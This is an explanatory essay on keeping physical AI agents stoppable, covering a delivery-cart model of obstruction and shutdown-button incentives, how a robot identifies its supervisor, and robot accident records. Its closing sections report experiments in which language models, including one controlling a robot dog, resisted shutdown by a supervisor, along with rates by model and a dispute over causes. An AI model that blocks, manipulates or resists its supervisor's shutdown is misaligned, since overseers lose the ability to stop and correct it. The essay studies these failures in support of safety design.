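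The third property, caution, is needed because an agent can make stopping it worse than letting it continue. Suppose the cart balances its load so badly that any sudden stop does 30 points of damage. A harmful delivery does only 20, so a vigilant supervisor correctly decides not to press the button. Nobody has deceived her and the button works, but if 40 per cent of deliveries are harmful, the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Caution rules this cart out because always stopping it would average −30.

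Together, the three properties guarantee that the agent does the supervisor no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she requests a shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

An agent that worked out for itself when to shut down could offer a similar guarantee without listening to her. *Human Control* distinguishes this agent from one that listens by considering what would happen if she changed her mind. An agent that relies on its own estimate of her interests may fail her then, even if it had been right until that point. The paper proves that obedience and vigilance are exactly what an agent needs to pass this test, for any change of mind that does not make the supervisor herself less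 vigilant.

The definition still allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power and still meet the definition, because a vigilant supervisor would have no reason to shut down an agent that did so much good overall.

### A value for her reach

The delivery cart can take her control into account through an extra reward, *v*, for every trip on which she could reach the button and stop the cart. Unlike a penalty for blocking her, *v* depends on her situation rather than on one particular action. The cart loses *v* if it parks in front of the button or stacks boxes there, and it can earn *v* by removing a box that somebody else left.

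Designers can combine *v* with a path-specific objective, which scores routes as though she won't press the button. The combined score counts her access to the button but not any deliveries lost if she presses it. The table compares two carts on the rearranged floor, where the route that blocks her is shorter. One cart counts the expected press and the other excludes presses.

| | Press counted | Press excluded, blocking is a shortcut |
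|---|---|---|
| Leave her way to the button free | 6 + *v* | 10 + *v* |
| Stand between her and the button | 9 | 11 |
| Value needed to keep her way free | More than 3 | More than 1 |
| The same, if the cart predicts her presses exactly | More than 9 | More than 1 |
| The same, if a delivery is worth 1,000 | More than 399 | More than 1 |

If the cart excludes presses, *v* only has to exceed the time saved by the shortcut, whatever the delivery is worth and however well the cart predicts her. That seems a strong reason to use both methods together. But the designers still have to choose *v*. If they set it to 2 and someone moves the shelves again so that the shortcut saves 3, the cart will block her.

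### Herding and lost understanding

A reward for keeping the supervisor near the button can also lead the cart to confine her. Suppose her desk is at the far end of the hall, too far away for her to reach the button in time. If *v* is 4 and the cart loses 1 by blocking the aisle to her desk, it gains 3 overall by keeping her away from it. She then has full control over the cart but can't get to her own desk. The designers could add a term for her general empowerment, which falls when the cart confines her, or they could penalise the cart only for blocking access that she would have had if it had stayed parked. The second change would stop rewarding the cart for herding her, but also for clearing away other people's boxes.

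The reward can also give the cart a preference about whether she presses the button. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers its button pressed or unpressed will try to bring that about. More patient agents will give up more now to influence a later press. Suppose the cart earns a *v* of 2 per trip only while it is in service, and 50 trips remain in the shift. If it takes later trips into account, a stop that lasts for the rest of the shift loses it 100 points, so a reward meant to protect her control gives it a reason to talk her out of using the button. The cart should therefore also earn *v* while it is stopped.

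A harder problem is that the supervisor's judgement can get worse while her access to the button remains perfect. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of AI-assisted work in which people made less mental effort, and relied too heavily on the system when they couldn't tell which outputs to check or reject. Suppose that after a year of smooth deliveries, the supervisor can no longer recognize a harmful one and stops 40 per cent of trips at random. The free route is then worth 0.36 × 10 + 0.24 × (−20) = −1.2 to her, compared with 6 when she stopped only the harmful ones. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, the same as that of the people who walked past the man trapped on the escalator.

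The formal definition of vigilance doesn't solve this, because whether she counts as vigilant depends on the information she has. If only 5 per cent of deliveries are harmful and she cannot tell which, letting one through is worth 8.5 on average. She can then be perfectly vigilant, never press the button, and let every harmful delivery through. Requiring vigilance prevents the agent from leaving her unable to act on what she knows, but it doesn't set a minimum for what she should know.

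### Weights, constraints and strict priorities

With a weighted term such as *v*, the cart will always accept a small enough risk to her control. If *v* is 12 and a route saves 0.5 but has a 1 per cent chance of blocking her, the expected loss is 0.12 and the cart takes the route. That may be sensible for a single trip, but over a thousand trips she would lose access about ten times.

*Human Control* instead proposes a hard constraint. The agent considers only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution, however valuable the delivery, and chooses the one with the highest task reward. But vigilance must hold with probability 1, and in a narrow aisle a passing cart might obstruct the supervisor for a few seconds on every trip. The only acceptable policy might then be to stay parked. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider requiring that human power never fall, but warn that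 this may be impossible to satisfy. A workable limit would have to allow some obstruction, such as delaying the supervisor by up to two seconds.

*Human Control* also acknowledges a circularity. Checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the supervisor. If designers could write that down, they could have the agent pursue it directly and would have much less need for a stop button. The paper suggests partial substitutes, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

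A third method, strict ranking, uses the task only to choose between options that leave her with equal control. Salge and Polani warn that exact ties hardly ever happen. There is nearly always some tiny way to increase a person's empowerment, so the agent would pursue only that objective. A cart of this kind might spend all day straightening boxes near the button instead of doing its task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to make strict priority practical. It gives the agent five separate objectives, with large gaps between their weights: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. It also limits the task reward, so that a finite weight can have the same effect as a strict ranking. If the reward for a trip can never exceed 11, a *v* of 12 outweighs any delivery for which the cart would certainly have to block her. The cart can still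 accept a small probability of blocking her, as in the 1 per cent example, unless the gap is much larger. The paper proves that the scheme works exactly in a single round of an off-switch game. For many rounds, with objectives learned from data, it proves only a bound on the probability of a violation. It identifies learning those objectives accurately as the remaining problem.

For a cart among people, a limit on obstruction seems better than either a plain weight or a strict ranking. Engineers can measure a two-second delay and check it in a safety filter, and a profitable delivery can't override the limit. The limit covers only the supervisor's physical access, though, so her understanding would need separate protection.

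### Indifference or preservation

If an agent is indifferent to the supervisor's control, its designers don't have to define control at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method, applicable to any goal, under which an agent neither prevents nor causes a press of its shutdown button. An indifferent agent has no reason to herd the supervisor, or to disable its pause button because it believes that she is better off with its help. Those failures come from having the agent increase a measure of her control. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they have their robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the best one.

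Supporters of preservation reply that an agent damages things it has no stake in. Which side is right depends on whether the supervisor's control will survive if the agent neither attacks nor protects it. *Human Control* makes this explicit, because its proof that a causally indifferent agent is shutdown instructable has to assume that the agent's preferred policies happen to be cautious and to keep the supervisor vigilant.

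That assumption is reasonable for a supervisor who carries a reliable pendant and can see the whole floor. Adding *v* would then bring new risks for little benefit. It is a poor assumption for a wall button among shelves that move every week, and a worse one for her understanding of the cart, which can fade even when nobody blocks anything. Perez gives some reason not to take the means of stopping for granted. His analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm found no stop in about 80 per cent. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means rather than the authority. This is only weak support for preservation, because two language models coded the incidents and the absence of a stop doesn't show that an agent removed one.

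The two views can be combined. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals and gives it an incentive to protect key parts of that layer. Holtman's proofs cover a large class of simulated worlds that contain nothing hostile enough to break the layer. But an agent can protect its own safety software and still park in front of the button. On a warehouse floor, it makes sense to give the supervisor a pendant first, then exclude her presses from the cart's planning and limit how much the cart can obstruct any access the pendant does not secure.

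## Can an agent pick out its supervisor in its model of the world?

A cart needs some part of its model to represent its supervisor before it can limit how much it obstructs her, learn from her pushes or hold her decision fixed. It doesn't need this to keep a separation distance, which treats everyone alike. In the examples so far, the model came with a part labelled "supervisor". A real cart starts with camera images, wheel speeds and radio signals, and has to use them to identify a person with the right to stop it.

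### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and acts on only through the controller. Since he isn't in the game, nothing in it can alter his brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels for input and output, and she is too small to hold a full model of her world. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, so she can change herself, and other things can change her.

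Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. Such an agent would receive stop commands through a fixed channel, and its designers could stipulate that anything arriving through that channel was the supervisor's order. On a warehouse floor, however, the cart, its code, the button, the tether and the supervisor are all parts of one physical state. A box that falls on the button sends the same signal as the supervisor's hand. The cart's wheels, which an engineer would count as output, can cut the cable that carries her commands to the cart.

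Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, also treat people as inseparable from the environment they work in. They conclude that an agent needs observations from which it can detect a person's wish to interrupt it. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't specify which of the cart's observations express her wish and which only reflect other events nearby.

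### Where the supervisor ends

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Even an agent's best policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

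A handler with a tether is much like Bohr's person with a stick. If the robot models her as ending at her skin, a tether snagged on a shelf is just another object, and the robot has no reason to free it. If the robot includes the tether as part of her, the snag is a loss of her control. Her control also depends on her radio and her line of sight. A stack of boxes between her and the cart stops her from seeing when to intervene, even though it touches neither of them.

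Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices about the system's boundary, which causes to consider, and what counts as a goal or as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

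Designers can probably leave open the dispute about where the supervisor really ends. They can draw the boundary around everything an intervention passes through, including her view of the cart, her hand, the button on her pendant and the motors. But that list differs in every building, and it changes whenever she puts the pendant down.

Letting the agent draw the boundary would be riskier. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest that an embodied agent may come to treat others as part of itself if their behaviour is reliable and coordinated with its own future. They hope that such an agent would protect other people's options as it protects its own. But a supervisor who lets every delivery through would count as more reliable than one who keeps stopping the cart. A cart that extended its care on this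 basis might protect the first supervisor and treat the second as an obstacle.

### A bystander in the same vest

Suppose the supervisor's shift ends at two o'clock and a colleague takes over. At one minute past two, the supervisor looks the same, wears the same vest and walks the same way, but her orders no longer count. A better camera wouldn't help the agent detect this change, because it isn't visible.

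A supervisor's authority depends on what people have agreed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the legal definition for the human case, in which one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. A learned model can only detect signs that usually accompany such an arrangement, such as an orange vest or a habit of standing near the control panel. These signs will be right most of the time, but they fail when a visitor borrows a vest or the supervisor wears her coat instead.

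Some robotics papers use the word "authority" for something else. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a person and a robot both issue movement commands, and the machine carries out a weighted average of the two. The robot's share is

*1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = κ × (αβ − τ) − δ*

Here α is the robot's confidence that it has understood what the person intends, and β is its confidence that it can carry out that intention. δ measures how much the two commands disagree, from 0 when they point in the same direction to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The constant κ sets how sharply the robot takes over, and τ sets the level of confidence at which it does so.

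Suppose κ is 10, τ is 0.5, and both confidences are 0.95. If the person steers in exactly the opposite direction to the robot, her command gets a weight of about 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they agree. This weighting may be a good way to help someone guide an arm with an imprecise controller, but it is unsuitable for a supervisor, whose right to stop the robot shouldn't shrink as the robot's confidence grows.

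### Categories that change after training

Engineers might find the part of a trained cart's model that responds to the supervisor and attach a rule to it, such as "keep this able to stop you". Further training can then change what that part represents.

For example, the model may begin with a category for the person who stops the cart. After more training, it may replace this with a broader category that predicts stops better, covering anything that can send a stop signal, including the wall button and the pendant. The cart could then satisfy the rule by staying within radio range of a pendant the supervisor has left on a shelf.

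Demski and Garrabrant discuss the general problem, called an *ontological crisis*, in which the things an agent values turn out not to exist in its improved model of the world. People's values mostly survive new discoveries in physics, because people value things such as friends and houses, which they don't define in terms of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens to values when these everyday categories shift. A supervisor exists only at the level of such categories, so if the supervisor's role rarely affects what the cart has to predict, a model could become more accurate while losing the category altogether.

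### Comparing an agent with a device

A robot might at least work out whether there is a person at the other end of its tether. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose describing a system in two ways and seeing which description makes its behaviour more probable. A *device* description lists reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. If both are equally likely at the start, then

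*P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]*

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was much more probable under the device description than under the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description.

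Now suppose a robot on a long, slack tether walks past a staircase 20 times and heads for the steps on ten of those trips. A handler pulls on exactly those ten trips, whereas a post never pulls. The agent description is that the holder wants to keep the robot off the stairs, with some unknown rate of mistakes. The device description is that the holder pulls at some unknown fixed rate. The formulas in *Agents and Devices* give these results:

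| What happens in 20 trips | Better description |
|---|---|
| The handler pulls on the ten trips towards the stairs | Agent, by about 185,000 to 1 |
| The post never pulls on the same trips | Device, by about 185,000 to 1 |
| The robot never heads for the stairs, and the holder never pulls | Neither |

The last row applies to both the handler and the post. The test can't distinguish a supervisor who has had no reason to intervene from a post, so a robot that relied on it would not recognise her until she first intervened.

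The large number in the first row also depends on how crude the device description is. If the description can include the robot's walking direction, "pull when the robot heads for the stairs" fits nearly as well as the goal does, and the advantage falls to about 6 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They also assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so someone has to decide where the system's boundary lies before running the test.

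### Asking whether it would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as though it wanted to stop the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

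"Discovering Agents" uses a mouse on an icy track as its main example, with cheese usually on the right. The experimenter moves the cheese to the left, lets the mouse learn about the change and sees whether it now goes left. A further check removes the effects of the mouse's choice, so an agent would have no reason to adapt. If a system still changes its behaviour, it is responding to something other than the consequences of its choice.

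To apply the test to the tether, suppose an engineer reprograms the robot so that a pull makes it speed up, and tells the handler. She stops pulling near the stairs and looks for another way to stop it. The post holds the rope as before. If pulls have no effect, she has no reason to adjust them. The test can therefore tell a handler from a post even if the handler has never had to intervene.

A robot should not run this experiment on its own supervisor, because the experiment changes what her pulls on the tether do. If the robot reversed the tether's effect to find out who was holding it, it would be tampering with her control. Designers can run the test in a simulator, or work through it as a thought experiment, as Kenton and colleagues also suggest.

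The result depends on whether the test includes the process that created a system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Suppose the handler ties the robot to a post while she has lunch. The post fails the test, but she would have tied the robot up some other way if the rope had worked differently, so she and the post together pass. This seems right, since a robot that untied itself would be escaping from her.

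The method's results also depend on which variables the model includes. If the robot's model includes the tension in the tether but leaves out the handler, the method labels the tension as the decision, and the robot could defer to the tether instead of the handler. The method also fails to find a separate supervisor in an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed as a design for deferring to one. Because the human and the robot share a utility function, the method assigns their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this.

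The test is still useful for checking a safety analysis. For example, it exposes a weakness in Everitt and colleagues' plan to reward a recommendation program for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often train such a predictor on past users' behaviour. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the predictor would change and so would the program's policy, so the program is adapting to its own influence on people. A cart that plans with a model of its supervisor could have the same flaw if engineers trained that model on her reactions to the cart.

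Neither test says anything about authority. A visitor who picks up the tether passes both.

### Badges, keys and permissions

Designers can avoid having the robot work out who its supervisor is by telling it who is in charge. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) lists criteria for a factory-ready robot, including that it take instructions only from securely identified and authorized people and have just one active operator at a time. *AgentRob* (2026), which describes robots that take instructions from an online forum, proposes turning forum roles into levels of permission, so authority would belong to an account regardless of who is using it.

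This solves the problem of the borrowed vest, as long as the supervisor keeps her key secure. At the end of a shift, the system moves the permission to her colleague, and the cart doesn't have to detect the change.

It is dangerous to let only authorized people stop the robot. A visitor who sees the cart about to crush someone should be able to halt it. It makes more sense to accept a stop from anyone and require a credential to restart the robot or give it a new task. The same approach works for a pull on the tether, which can't include a credential. The robot can stop for any firm pull without working out who or what caused it, although it will sometimes stop needlessly, such as when the tether snags.

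*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts permissions in a separate software layer between the agent and the robot, where a safety filter would also sit. The agent proposes an action, such as grasping an object. The layer checks whether the current setting permits the action, then allows, modifies or refuses it, or refers it to a person. The layer also monitors the action as it runs. People specify in advance who must approve what and who may interrupt or take over, so the agent does not decide either.

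In a simulation of an arm on a mobile base, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorized actions. It blocked every request that lacked a required human approval, although the approvals were random signals and no people took part. It intercepted only 24.8 per cent of violations in which someone was too close. Qin and colleagues explain that the layer ignores the proximity signal except in settings labelled as shared with humans, so it gives little protection to somebody who walks into an area without that label.

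An agent that locates its supervisor by a credential also can't tell when she and the credential are in different places. Suppose the cart gets a value *v* of 4 whenever the supervisor can reach the button, and it locates her by her badge. On the floor where the blocking route is a shortcut, leaving her way free is worth 10 + 4 = 14 and blocking her is worth 11, so the cart leaves her way free. If she hangs her jacket beside the button with the badge on it, the badge is within reach of the button whatever the cart does. Blocking her is then worth 11 + 4 = 15, compared with 14 for leaving her way free, so the cart takes the shortcut. Making *v* larger wouldn't help, because the cart gets it on both routes.

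Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their layer if commands reach the robot through a single channel, and engineers can build a machine that works this way. But the cart also affects the supervisor by taking up space, blocking her view and moving boxes, and the proof doesn't cover those effects.

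## What caused the recorded failures

A reader can see from a table of numbers why the delivery cart obstructed its supervisor. When a real machine hurts someone or keeps running after a stop order, the only record is a video, a few lines in an accident register or, at best, a log. People then disagree about the cause, which determines what needs repair.

A cart could run over its supervisor's foot beside the stop button for several reasons. Its scanner may not detect anything below her knees. The floor may be wet, although engineers trained the cart only on dry concrete. Or the cart may have been rushing to get between her and the button. Asking which change would have prevented the accident can help identify the cause.

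| Cause | What goes wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The machine's model leaves out the person, her order or her tether, or gets them wrong | A correct model |
| Untrained physical conditions | The machine's body or surroundings behave in a way its training never covered | Training in those conditions, or not running the machine in them |
| Conflict with the task | The machine registers the order correctly, but obeying would cost it the task | An objective or instruction that puts the order first |

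A better scanner helps against misperception but, like better prediction, can make a conflict with the task worse.

### People missing from the robot's model

In 1979 a robot arm that retrieved parts at an American car factory struck and killed a worker. The arm kept working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. This was the first robot-related death in the United States, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, of the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless".

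The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots, and most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial machines, which work behind fences and need no model of people until someone steps inside.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the descriptions give details, the work was mostly freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The typical victim was working on the robot and was presumably authorised to stop it. Maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the cases up to 2004 and 73 per cent of the later ones, but the increase may only reflect better records, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

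The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an official summary of a death in 2018. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart three robots. The worker watched two full cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the robot came down on the worker's head. The robot was apparently repeating a movement it had already made twice, regardless of the worker's presence.

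In November 2023, a robot at a South Korean vegetable packaging plant crushed a man who had come to check whether it was working properly. He was carrying a box, which probably triggered the robot. A police official quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) said the robot wasn't sophisticated enough to confuse him with a box. Its sensors identified boxes, and it seems to have had no category for people. Better recognition of boxes wouldn't have saved him. The robot needed a separate way to detect people, or somebody had to keep the power off while he was within reach.

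### A stop that ended by itself

Driverless forklifts do watch for obstacles. One of them killed a worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015, and Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, describe what investigators think happened:

1. The forklift's sensors detected a piece of plastic in its path, so it stopped and sounded an alarm.
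2. The worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull the plastic away. He was outside the area the sensors covered.
3. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its job.
4. The forks came down and crushed him.

The manufacturer required workers to trigger a separate emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and the worker who was crushed apparently hadn't done so. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed* (2018) notes that torn pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors. Removing it was therefore probably routine. A forklift that will move once an obstacle is gone also looks much like one that will stay put until someone restarts it.

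The forklift's model wrongly treated a clear path as permission to continue. Restarting automatically once the path clears is safe only if the sensors cover every place where a person could be. A robot that waits for an operator's acknowledgement, like the humanoid described earlier, doesn't depend on complete sensor coverage.

In Ohio, a worker was reaching for the safety switch underneath an automated guided vehicle when a wheel moved and ran over his hand. The designers had put the switch beside a wheel, which made intervening dangerous without any motive on the vehicle's part. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 1,076 injury claims, the largest collection so far.

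The yearly number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed, which is plausible, although they counted claims rather than injuries per robot. The total is also a poor measure of how robots behave around people, because the robot had no power in 19 per cent of the claims, and about a fifth of all claims came from strains and overexertion, for example from lifting parts.

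*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyses more serious accidents, using 77 cases that employers reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly leg and foot fractures. The study recommends collision avoidance that detects individual extremities. A robot that represents its supervisor as one point on a floor plan could keep its distance from that point and still roll over her hand.

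Deaths have continued since Layne's count ended. OSHA's list of investigations with the keyword "robot" includes a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. It also includes a death from natural causes, so counting every entry would overstate how many people robots have killed.

### Commands that nobody meant to give

Some machines have hurt people while carrying out exactly the command they received. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a worker who was inside a machine in 1994, adjusting it for a different wheel size. He was holding the robot's controls and apparently activated the robot while bending over to check the settings. The robot came in to remove the wheel and crushed him against it.

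Schoonover and colleagues report a similar accident with a remote-controlled demolition machine. Its operator wore the controller at his waist and bumped it against the machine while moving a power cable. The machine moved and pinned him against a wall. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) describes a milder case at a restaurant in California, where someone accidentally started a more vigorous dance routine and staff had to restrain the robot.

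These failures also count as misperception, though the robot was wrong about what the person wanted rather than where she was. It acted on a control signal that nobody had meant to send. An unintended stop usually wastes a few minutes, while an unintended start can kill someone, which is another reason to make a robot easier to stop than to start.

A robot can also use a person as the model for its movements. In December 2025 a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicked its operator while copying his movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects press reports that attribute the kick to different causes, some to a delay and others to an error in measuring distance. Its summaries are machine-written, so the details are uncertain. On either account, the robot was instructed to copy his movements, and doing so accurately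 would not by itself prevent it from hitting him.

### Two humanoids on supports

Two videos from 2025 show another Unitree humanoid, the H1, thrashing while it hung from a support. The H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. The incidents look alike, but they happened in different places and have different explanations.

The earlier video, apparently from a Chinese factory, spread in May. The robot flails its limbs beside two engineers, who dodge the blows. According to heise's *Malfunction*, one of them repositioned the support, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. Nobody was hurt.

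A commentator on YouTube suggested that the robot had reacted to the pull of its tether as if it were falling. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports this explanation and notes that the tether ran from the robot's head to a stand. A balance controller compares the body's position with its target position and moves the limbs to reduce the difference. On the ground, the feet push against the floor and the body straightens. If a tether holds the head, the same movements may only make the body swing, so the difference remains and the controller keeps correcting.

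If that explanation is right, the robot misperceived the restraint. It registered the tether's pull as a loss of balance, and its model had no way to represent a tether that people had attached on purpose. But Unitree had not confirmed the explanation when New Atlas published it. The article also mentions that a program may not have run as expected, and heise gives a coding error as the probable cause. If so, the tether may not have contributed to the failure.

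The July incident has a better source, because the handler explained it himself. Cix Liv, who works for REK, a company that stages robot fights, says in Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* that it happened because his team "ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy controls the legs, arms and torso together. The robot knocked over equipment and brought down the crane that was holding it.

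A policy trained on solid ground has learned how the robot moves when a foot presses on the floor. When the feet are in the air, pressing down doesn't have that effect, and the policy receives combinations of sensor readings that may never have occurred in training. Even a policy trained to recover from pushes would probably have had a floor under it throughout. Liv's explanation therefore puts this case under untrained physical conditions, since the failure could have happened with the robot's sensors working perfectly.

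The July video also warrants some caution. Nobody had independently verified it when Ngo (2025) described it in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to share it so that he could pay for repairs. But his explanation blames his own team, which makes it easier to believe.

Neither video is evidence that a robot wanted to escape. A robot would have an instrumental incentive to get loose only if the support was preventing it from doing some task, and none of the explanations includes such a task. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose for agents would help here. If thrashing had tightened the tether, a robot trying to free itself would have had a reason to stop, whereas a balance controller would have kept correcting. Nobody ran such a test, and switching off a 47-kilogram robot that was swinging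 its arms was the right priority.

Handlers hang robots from supports to keep them from falling, but if either explanation is right, this safety measure created the conditions for the failure. Engineers need to test a robot's controller on a tether if the robot will work on one.

### The robot dog and the shutdown button

Every case so far can be explained without assuming that hurting or obstructing someone helped the machine achieve its goal. Accident registers are unlikely to show a case where it did, because they record the injury and the equipment, and the older robots could not plan around a person. Researchers have therefore set up such cases deliberately.

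In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported trials in which a large language model controlled a robot dog. The model's task was to patrol a room. It received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. The room contained a big red button labeled as the dog's shutdown button. Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action rather than immediately.

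When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown.

| Setting | Trials with resistance | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| Simulation | 52 of 100 | 52% | 42 to 62% |

Ten physical trials are too few to tell whether the model resisted shutdown less on a real robot than in simulation, but they do show that it can resist with a real person and a real button. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

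This failure differs from those in the accident records because the model had the relevant facts. It had seen the person, the button and the press, so a better camera would not have helped. It may have lacked a clear ranking of stopping above patrolling. Its instructions were to patrol, and it had to infer from a label and a press that stopping mattered more. The delay between the press and the shutdown also gave it time to act, which a button wired to the motors would not have done.

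In text-only tests in 2025, some models also acted against a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut them down.

### Unclear instructions or a conflict with the task

The dispute over why models do this centres on an experiment that involved no robot. A model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut it down, so it cannot both comply and finish the task. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who also work at Palisade, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials.

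According to Thorstad's summary of their results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when given no instruction about it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2 per cent. All three models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

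Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions caused the failures. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the maths test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
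| Shutdown has priority over everything else, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent failure rate looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless acts such as trying to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance. Some of Gemini's failures were misunderstandings, in which it stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The directions in the third version corrected that.

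Gemini's written reasoning also shows suspicion that the situation was a test. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the failures in the first version, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. A model that believes it should find a way round an obstacle isn't necessarily resisting its user, but a supervisor whose robot makes that mistake is no safer than if it had resisted.

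Given the same clarified instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, each complied in all 500 runs. The team concludes that the results suggest a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and give little evidence of a drive to survive. It does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.4 per cent.

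The evidence against a survival drive is fairly strong. A model that valued its own continuation should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped, and should also have resisted after finishing the maths problems, but Gemini did neither. The delivery cart has no survival drive either, yet it still blocks its supervisor. It gains by blocking her only while pressing the button could still prevent the delivery. If she could press it only after the box had arrived, leaving her alone would be worth 10 and blocking her 9, so the cart would leave her alone.

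A commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly objected that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but give more weight to a clear instruction. One of the investigators replied that resisting shutdown because it would end a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce. The results fit the narrower explanation and are no evidence for the broader one. The commenter answered that the narrower reasoning was the original worry, since it applies to almost any task.

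The commenter's argument is stronger when the supervisor is in the same room. That supervisor needs the button to work during the task, and it doesn't help her much that the robot has no desire to survive. The two explanations are also compatible, since a conflict with the task can lead the model to resist, and an unclear instruction doesn't rule that out.

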